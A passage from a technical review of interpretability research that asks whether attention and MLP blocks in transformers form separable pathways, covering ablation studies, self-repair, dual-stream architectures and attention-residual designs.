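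The two functions separate less clearly in other models. Ablating concept heads in OLMo-2-7b also damaged nonsense copying, and ablating token heads in Pythia-6.9b also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of copying may still be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others.

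They also compared concept heads with function vector heads, which carry information about which task to do. Patching concept heads from one translation prompt into another changed which word the model produced but not its language, while patching function vector heads changed the language but not the word. This is a double dissociation of what the heads carry. But in both Llama models, the same head ranked first in both groups, so the groups aren't fully separate.

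Both copying routes run through attention heads. The concept heads also read from the ends of words, where earlier layers have put information about the whole word. Some of that information probably comes from MLPs. So the results support separate routes through the network, but not a division between attention and MLP blocks.

### Recall, reasoning and language

A dissociation between recall and reasoning would have to work in both directions. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) hypothesizes that disrupting recall circuits should impair factual retrieval and leave reasoning intact, while disrupting reasoning circuits should impair reasoning and leave retrieval intact.

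Many experiments test how removing a component affects only one function. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing certain single heads from the last layer of Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy on school maths problems by about 60 percentage points, while removing most other heads in that layer had little effect. The paper calls the heads with large effects reasoning heads. To justify that name, experiments would also have to show that the model can still recall facts without them. A head in the last layer could equally control some routine part of writing out an answer, in which case removing it would harm performance on many tasks.

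*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a full test. It examines six models on 46 tasks, grouped into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The researchers selected the 0.1% of neurons most specific to a task, ablated them, and tested the model on other tasks. Ablating language neurons disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in the other domains by less than 0.5%. After this ablation, the models made grammatical errors but could mostly still reason. When physical-reasoning neurons were ablated, the models wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

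This is good evidence that one function can be damaged without much effect on others that share the same stream. The language neurons were the only selective neurons in the early layers, whose output every later block can read, yet damaging them hardly affected the other domains. However, the method selects only the 0.1% of neurons most specialised for one task over others, so it can't show that the rest of the network is similarly divided. Ablating two domains' neurons together would show whether either group compensates for the loss of the other.

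Dong and colleagues trained small models with parts frozen and found a similar crossed pattern between retrieving information from the text and recalling information stored during training. This test differs from removing part of a finished model because the rest of the network could adapt to the frozen part during training.

Whether two functions appear dissociated can depend on the measure. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares circuits for formal language tasks, which concern the rules of a language, with circuits for functional tasks, which concern its use. The two groups of tasks aren't dissociated when measured by how many components their circuits share, but there is some evidence that they are when measured by how well one task's circuit can perform another task. These measures could disagree because two circuits that differ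 in only a few components might still be unable to perform each other's tasks if those components are essential.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about interpreting a set of heads. It looks for heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble those of people with aphasia, a language disorder that brain damage can cause. In GPT-2 XL, removing one set of 244 heads produced the pattern of Wernicke's aphasia on a task about Cinderella, and removing another set of 188 produced it on a task about a sandwich. The two sets shared 92 heads, more than twice as many as expected by chance. But removing only the shared heads produced the pattern on neither task, and the same was true of all seven pairs of sets that shared any heads. It would therefore be wrong to treat the overlap as the function's location.

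### How self-repair distorts ablations

All these tests rely on the assumption that removing a component shows what it did. But later components often change their output in response and make up for some of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that required factual recall. When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs normally reduced the score of the model's top answer, but they reduced it less when the attention that supported this answer was missing. At the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off components at random, which earlier researchers had suspected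 as the cause of such compensation.

The MLP response matters for the question of separate pathways because it is a dependence between attention and MLPs that a single ablation hides. Around layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs. But McGrath and colleagues describe the layers as "relatively loosely coupled", since ablating one attention layer changed the contributions of only a few later ones. This suggests near-decomposability only in each layer's direct contribution to the top answer's score, which is all they measured. The ablation could have changed other information in the stream.

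Self-repair can hide a component's function, because removing the component may have little effect even if it matters. It can also create a false dissociation. Suppose component A contributes equally to two tasks, but only task 1 has a backup. Removing A then harms only task 2, so A wrongly appears to be specialized for task 2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text:

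$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in what the ablated head adds directly to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The study found self-repair in many late heads across several model families. On average it offset only part of the lost contribution, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original contribution.

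Perhaps 30% of the compensation seen after removing a head came from normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream's vector shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. This can happen even if no other component takes over the head's function.

### Whether backups switch on

GPT-2 small's circuit for completing the sentence about Mary and John has well-documented backups. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three main name movers lowers the score for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group separately, a large positive interaction.

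A positive interaction can arise even if the backups don't switch on when the main heads fail. Suppose that a main head A writes 4 and a backup B writes 3 minus half of what A writes. B then writes 1, and the total is 5. Removing A lowers the total by 2, removing B lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 5, so the interaction is 2. A backup that wrote 1 while A was working and 3 after A was removed would give the same results. The two kinds of backup differ only when A is weakened but still present. With A at half strength, B writes 2 under the fixed formula, while a backup with a switch writes either 1 or 3.

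Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test in their experiment on true and false statements by changing the neurons behind the verdict in several steps. The contributions of most later components changed roughly linearly. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the steps in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model (1 would be perfect). Most of these components had already been counteracting the signal, and they counteracted it less as it shrank.

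This also suggests why self-repair looks noisy. Replacing a neuron's value with zero or an average weakens its signal by a different amount on each prompt, and can reverse it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, but their evidence comes from one task at one answer position and from the name-completion circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, so the causes probably vary with the task and the type of ablation.

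### Allowing for self-repair

One remedy is to stop the other components from responding. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, did this in Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion weights, on the same kind of name-completion task. They split the damage from removing retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its score, into

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

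$D$ is the contribution the removed heads made before removal, and $H$ is the harm that remains at the output. $R$ is the release of copy suppression. Some heads lower the score of a name the model is already about to predict, so they subtract less when support for that name falls. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

When the deficit was 0.5 logits, the smallest model recovered all of it, while about 0.38 remained in the largest. Copy suppression explains much of the difference. It subtracted about 1.1 logits in the intact smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest had less suppression to remove.

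Gupta and colleagues then repeated a somewhat larger ablation while holding selected heads at the outputs they had in the undamaged model:

| Model | Deficit | Harm with normal responses | Harm with backups held | Harm with backups and copy suppression held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

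In the smallest model, the score rises slightly after an ordinary ablation, which would suggest that the retrieval heads don't matter at all. Holding the responses fixed reveals nearly all of the heads' contribution. But in the 2.8-billion-parameter model the harm is about twice the deficit, so this method doesn't simply uncover the removed heads' true contribution. Gupta and colleagues held only the backups that responded helpfully, and other heads may have responded in ways that lowered the score. The held heads also act as if the missing heads were still there, which puts the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce.

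On this task, larger models repair less of the damage from ablation, at least within the Pythia family, but this doesn't necessarily make ablations more trustworthy in them. Even in the largest model, preventing the backups from responding raised the harm by about 0.3 logits. The net response of the attention heads was only 0.07, perhaps because large helpful and harmful responses nearly cancelled.

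Removing components together avoids having to hold anything fixed, but it requires knowing which ones to remove. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks heads by how much more damage their removal does after the main heads have been removed. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a documented backup head above another head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage is done.

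Its results on other mechanisms are much weaker. Across twelve further tests in four groups, the ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a main set of heads to start from. If A has an unsuspected backup and seems unimportant in the intact model, researchers may never include A in that set. An apparent dissociation is therefore most convincing when it persists after researchers remove each part along with its most likely backups, though an unexamined backup could still be compensating for one of the parts.

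## Transformers built with separate streams

Shared weights and self-repair make functions hard to separate in an ordinary transformer, so some researchers have changed the architecture instead. It is easy to design a network in which attention and MLP blocks are completely independent. Give each type of block its own stream, start both streams from the token embeddings, and let each block read and write only its own:

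$$t_{\ell+1} = t_\ell + \text{Attn}_\ell(N(t_\ell)), \qquad c_{\ell+1} = c_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(N(c_\ell))$$

If the model unembeds each stream separately and adds the logits, the interaction between the attention and MLP blocks is exactly zero. But the MLPs in this model never receive anything from other positions, so they can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, as the direct path does in an attention-only model.

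Designs that work well therefore separate less than this. They restrict where blocks write or change what blocks read.

### Separate writing in the Dual-Stream Transformer

The Dual-Stream Transformer, which Kerce and Fox introduced in March 2026, separates the writing. Attention adds its output only to a token stream $t$, which starts as the token embeddings. MLPs add theirs only to a context stream $c$, which starts at zero:

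$$t_{\ell+1} = t_\ell + \text{Attn}_\ell\big(N(t_\ell + c_\ell),\; t_\ell\big), \qquad c_{\ell+1} = c_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell\big(N(t_\ell + c_\ell)\big)$$

The MLPs read the sum of both streams, and so do attention's queries and keys. Only attention's values come from the token stream alone. (As written, the two blocks of a layer run in parallel.)

Writing to separate streams does little to make the blocks independent. In the small nonlinear network from before, with the MLP one layer after the attention block, the token stream starts at 1 and attention raises it to 2. The MLP reads the sum of the streams, 2, and writes 0.5 to the context stream. Although only MLPs write to the context stream, that 0.5 would be 0 without attention.

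One can even split an ordinary transformer's stream in the same way, just by keeping accounts:

$$h_\ell = \Big(h_0 + \sum_{k} a_k\Big) + \sum_{k} m_k$$

The restriction on values changes the computation most, because it stops attention in the Dual-Stream Transformer from carrying any MLP output to another position. An MLP can affect other positions only by changing where heads attend. This would rule out the usual account of factual recall, in which MLPs add stored facts about a subject and attention in later layers extracts the answer. Attention would instead have to copy the subject's name to the end of the prompt, where an MLP could retrieve the fact.

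Kerce and Fox tested the design by training models with fewer than 30 million weights on school teaching materials. The validation loss was 2.58 with a single stream and 2.67 with two. That difference lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 9%, a modest drop for a model this small.

### What removing a stream shows

Kerce and Fox then removed or replaced each stream in a trained model. (Its starting loss of 2.85 doesn't match the 2.67 above, so it evidently comes from a different run or evaluation.)

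| Change | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | |
| Token stream set to zero | 3.89 | 36% |
| Token stream replaced with random token embeddings | 3.65 | 28% |
| Context stream set to zero | 3.12 | 9.5% |

They take these results to confirm that the streams are functionally separate. The results do show that neither stream can fully replace the other. But the token stream holds both the embeddings and attention's output, so setting it to zero also deletes the model's most direct record of the current word. The 36% therefore doesn't measure what attention contributes. A better test would reset the token stream to the original embeddings, which would remove only what attention had added.

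Kerce and Fox also misread the result for random embeddings. They write that random embeddings do more damage than zeros, and conclude that the model relies on specific learned structure in the token stream. Their figures show that random embeddings do less damage than zeros, 28% against 36%. The model does need the right embeddings, since random ones still raise the loss by 0.80. But zeroing raises it by 1.04, even though it adds no false information. At least 0.24 of that increase, about 23%, therefore seems to come from the abnormal state that zeroing creates rather than from the information it removes.

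Another version of the model keeps the token stream fixed at the embeddings throughout. Its loss was 2.66, so freezing the stream cost nothing. It would be easy to conclude that attention's output hardly matters, but attention still runs in this version and simply writes elsewhere. The update rule appears in a companion paper, Kerce and Fox's *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (2026):

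$$c_{\ell+1} = c_\ell + \text{Attn}_\ell\big(N(t_0 + c_\ell),\; t_0\big) + \text{MLP}_\ell\big(N(t_0 + c_\ell)\big)$$

Both types of block now write to the context stream. The result shows that attention doesn't need a stream of its own. It also means that the version Kerce and Fox recommend for maximum transparency no longer separates attention outputs from MLP outputs. That version still separates the original words from everything the model computes about them.

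### Separate streams without separate functions

The companion paper compares a standard transformer with three frozen-stream models, all trained on simple children's stories. Kerce and Fox report that freezing the stream did not produce specialised heads by itself, but they got specialised heads when they also stopped attention heads from mixing their contents. The best head in that model attended to the right noun for a pronoun in 48.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for the standard transformer's best head. These scores are close, so the main difference was that the model's good heads were closer together.

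They also suppressed heads whose attention depended heavily on word order, and measured whether the model still preferred the sensible noun in sentences such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it". The damage, relative to the variation between sentences, was 0.158 in the model with specialised heads, 0.298 in the standard model, and 0.672 in the third frozen-stream model, which also restricted mixing in the MLPs. The least and the most damage therefore both occurred in models with separate streams.

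Even the best result is weak evidence that the model's handling of meaning stayed intact. In that model, the preference for the sensible noun fell from 0.0058 to 0.0008, a loss of 86%, compared with 66% in the worst model. The standardised effect was small mainly because the preference was tiny to begin with.

In a more direct test, *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) compares two six-layer models with the same frozen-stream design but different training. The control learned to predict the next token from its last layer only, as transformers normally do. The other model also had to predict it from every earlier layer.

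In the model with the extra training signal, removing one pair of heads mainly affected capitalisation and removing another pair mainly affected the gender of pronouns, which is close to a double dissociation. In the control model, removing the supposed capitalisation heads affected gender more than capitalisation. Both models had the same separate streams, so the streams can't explain the difference.

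The evidence is thin, though. There were 8 test cases for capitalisation and 16 for gender. The reported effect of the first pair on capitalisation is 11.4% in a table but 2.7% in a chart. Kerce also removed the same-numbered heads from both models, although heads with the same number may have different functions after separate training runs. The comparison also lacked a single-stream model with the extra training signal, so the separate streams may not be necessary.

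Adding streams can also create more copies of the same information. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter model with four parallel streams that mix at every block, much like the stack of vectors in DeepSeek-V4. They set two streams to zero, then restored one.

For one pair, removing only the first stream did about 25% as much damage as removing both, and removing only the second did about 19%. The separate losses add up to less than half of the joint loss. This large positive interaction suggests that the two streams are substantially redundant. Peng and colleagues also found less balanced pairs, but none in which neither stream was of much use without the other.

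### Letting each block choose what it reads

Attention residuals, the weighted mixtures mentioned at the start, change the reading instead. Number the attention and MLP blocks in one sequence, and let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_i$ the output of block $i$. In the Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026), block $\ell$ reads

$$z_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_{i\to\ell}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i\to\ell} = \text{softmax}_i\big(w_\ell \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)$$

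RMSNorm, the root-mean-square normalisation described earlier, keeps outputs from getting more weight just because they are large. The learned vector $w_\ell$ is the only part specific to the reading block. It starts at zero, so every source initially has the same weight. The weights also vary from token to token because the outputs they depend on do.

In a 16-layer model, this reduced the loss from 1.766 to 1.737. Learned weights that stayed the same for every text reduced it only to 1.749, so part of the benefit comes from choosing sources according to the text.

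The weights also show, for any token, what share of an MLP's input came from the embedding, each attention block and each earlier MLP. In an ordinary transformer, the corresponding coefficients are all 1, so they don't show which outputs a block draws on most.

The Kimi Team found that attention blocks spread their weight fairly widely across earlier outputs, while MLPs concentrated theirs on recent ones. They regard this as consistent with attention routing information and MLPs working locally. But they found that each block generally gave the most weight to the output just before it. For an MLP, that is the attention block of the same layer, and for an attention block it is usually the previous layer's MLP. So the strongest visible connections run between the two types of block, the opposite of what we would expect if they formed separate pathways.

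Large models usually provide less detail about what each block reads, because storing every block's output takes a lot of memory. The Kimi Team's 48-billion-parameter model therefore adds up the outputs of six consecutive blocks to form one source, and has nine such sources plus the embedding. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that groups eight blocks, four attention and four MLP. (The MLP blocks in both models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their smaller networks for each token.) A weight on one of these sources doesn't show whether the block is reading attention output or MLP output.

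### What the reading weights leave out

The size of a source's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight. Suppose the embedding is 1, an attention output is 3, and an MLP's input is their weighted sum, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 respectively. Each contributes 0.75 to the input, although the embedding has three times the weight.

A source's effect on the answer can also be very different from its weight, as with the embedding in the experiments described earlier from *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*. In the same study, the most recently completed group of blocks received 8.5–9.9% of the weight, but removing it barely changed the answer. The embedding mattered most to early MLPs, and distant sources mattered most to late attention blocks, so an average over the whole network can hide where a source matters.

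The weights also show only the immediate sources of a block's input. If an attention block takes 90% of its input from one MLP, that MLP's output may still depend on earlier attention blocks. Following the weights back another step doesn't show how much, because the MLP is nonlinear and its output doesn't divide into definite shares from each source.

How much the weights reveal depends on what counts as a source. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) examines a version in which the sources are running totals instead of individual outputs. Neighbouring totals share most of their contents, so they get similar scores, and the largest weight in deep layers fell to about 0.2. When the sources were only what each block had added, the largest weight stayed around 0.6. Evenly spread weights may therefore mean that the sources are nearly the same, not that the block needs information from all of them.

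### Separate reads for parts of a block's input

The original scheme gives the whole vector one set of weights. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, divide the vector into slices and let each slice choose its own sources. For slice $s$,

$$z_{\ell,[s]} = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha^{(s)}_{i\to\ell}\, v_{i,[s]}$$

If different parts of the stream belonged to different pathways, one might expect this freedom to help greatly. The table lists the validation losses.

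| Model size | Ordinary sum | One set of weights | 4 or 8 slices | 16 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.031 | 2.970 | 2.969 | 2.996 |
| 350 million | 2.997 | 2.876 | 2.848 | 2.895 |
| 1 billion | 2.894 | 2.759 | 2.754 | 2.825 |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing sources at all. A few slices help slightly more, but 16 slices are worse than a single set of weights. The Kimi Team had also tried 16 slices, found that they hurt, and concluded that when an output is relevant, it is "relevant as a whole". That conclusion is too strong, since they might have seen a small gain with fewer slices. The gain also depends on the data. In a second experiment on web text, the billion-parameter model with one set of weights did worse than the ordinary sum, while the sliced version kept its advantage. However, those runs used an older initialization method.

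The slices learn different weights for reading. In the billion-parameter model, these weights differed from the average across slices by up to 0.28, compared with 0.067 for random choices. But the slices don't form separate streams, because each block's weight matrices can combine them all as soon as the block has read them.

Wang (2026), in *Role-Decoupled Attention Residuals*, separates the reads by their role in attention. Queries and keys, which determine where a head looks, share one mixture of earlier outputs. Values, which determine what it copies, get another:

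$$z^{QK}_\ell = \sum_i \alpha^{QK}_{i\to\ell}\, s_i, \qquad z^{V}_\ell = \sum_i \alpha^{V}_{i\to\ell}\, s_i$$

Here $s_i$ are the available sources. The Dual-Stream Transformer builds in a fixed version of this difference, since its values read one stream and its queries and keys read both. Wang's model learns how much the two reads should differ.

The change lowered the loss in all ten matched pairs of training runs, by an average of 0.030 in models with 120 million weights and 0.025 in models with 343 million. In single runs, averaging two computed mixtures or fixing the value weights at equal shares gave practically no benefit, so the benefit seems to come from learning a separate read for the values. But the benefit shrank during training, from 0.065 to 0.030 in the smaller models, and might shrink further in longer runs.

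The two sets of weights were also still clearly different at the end of training, though Wang notes that this doesn't show that every difference is useful. The improved loss is better evidence that finding a position and copying from it benefit from different information. But the separation is between two functions within attention. Both reads draw on the same sources, and apart from the embedding, those sources combine attention and MLP outputs.
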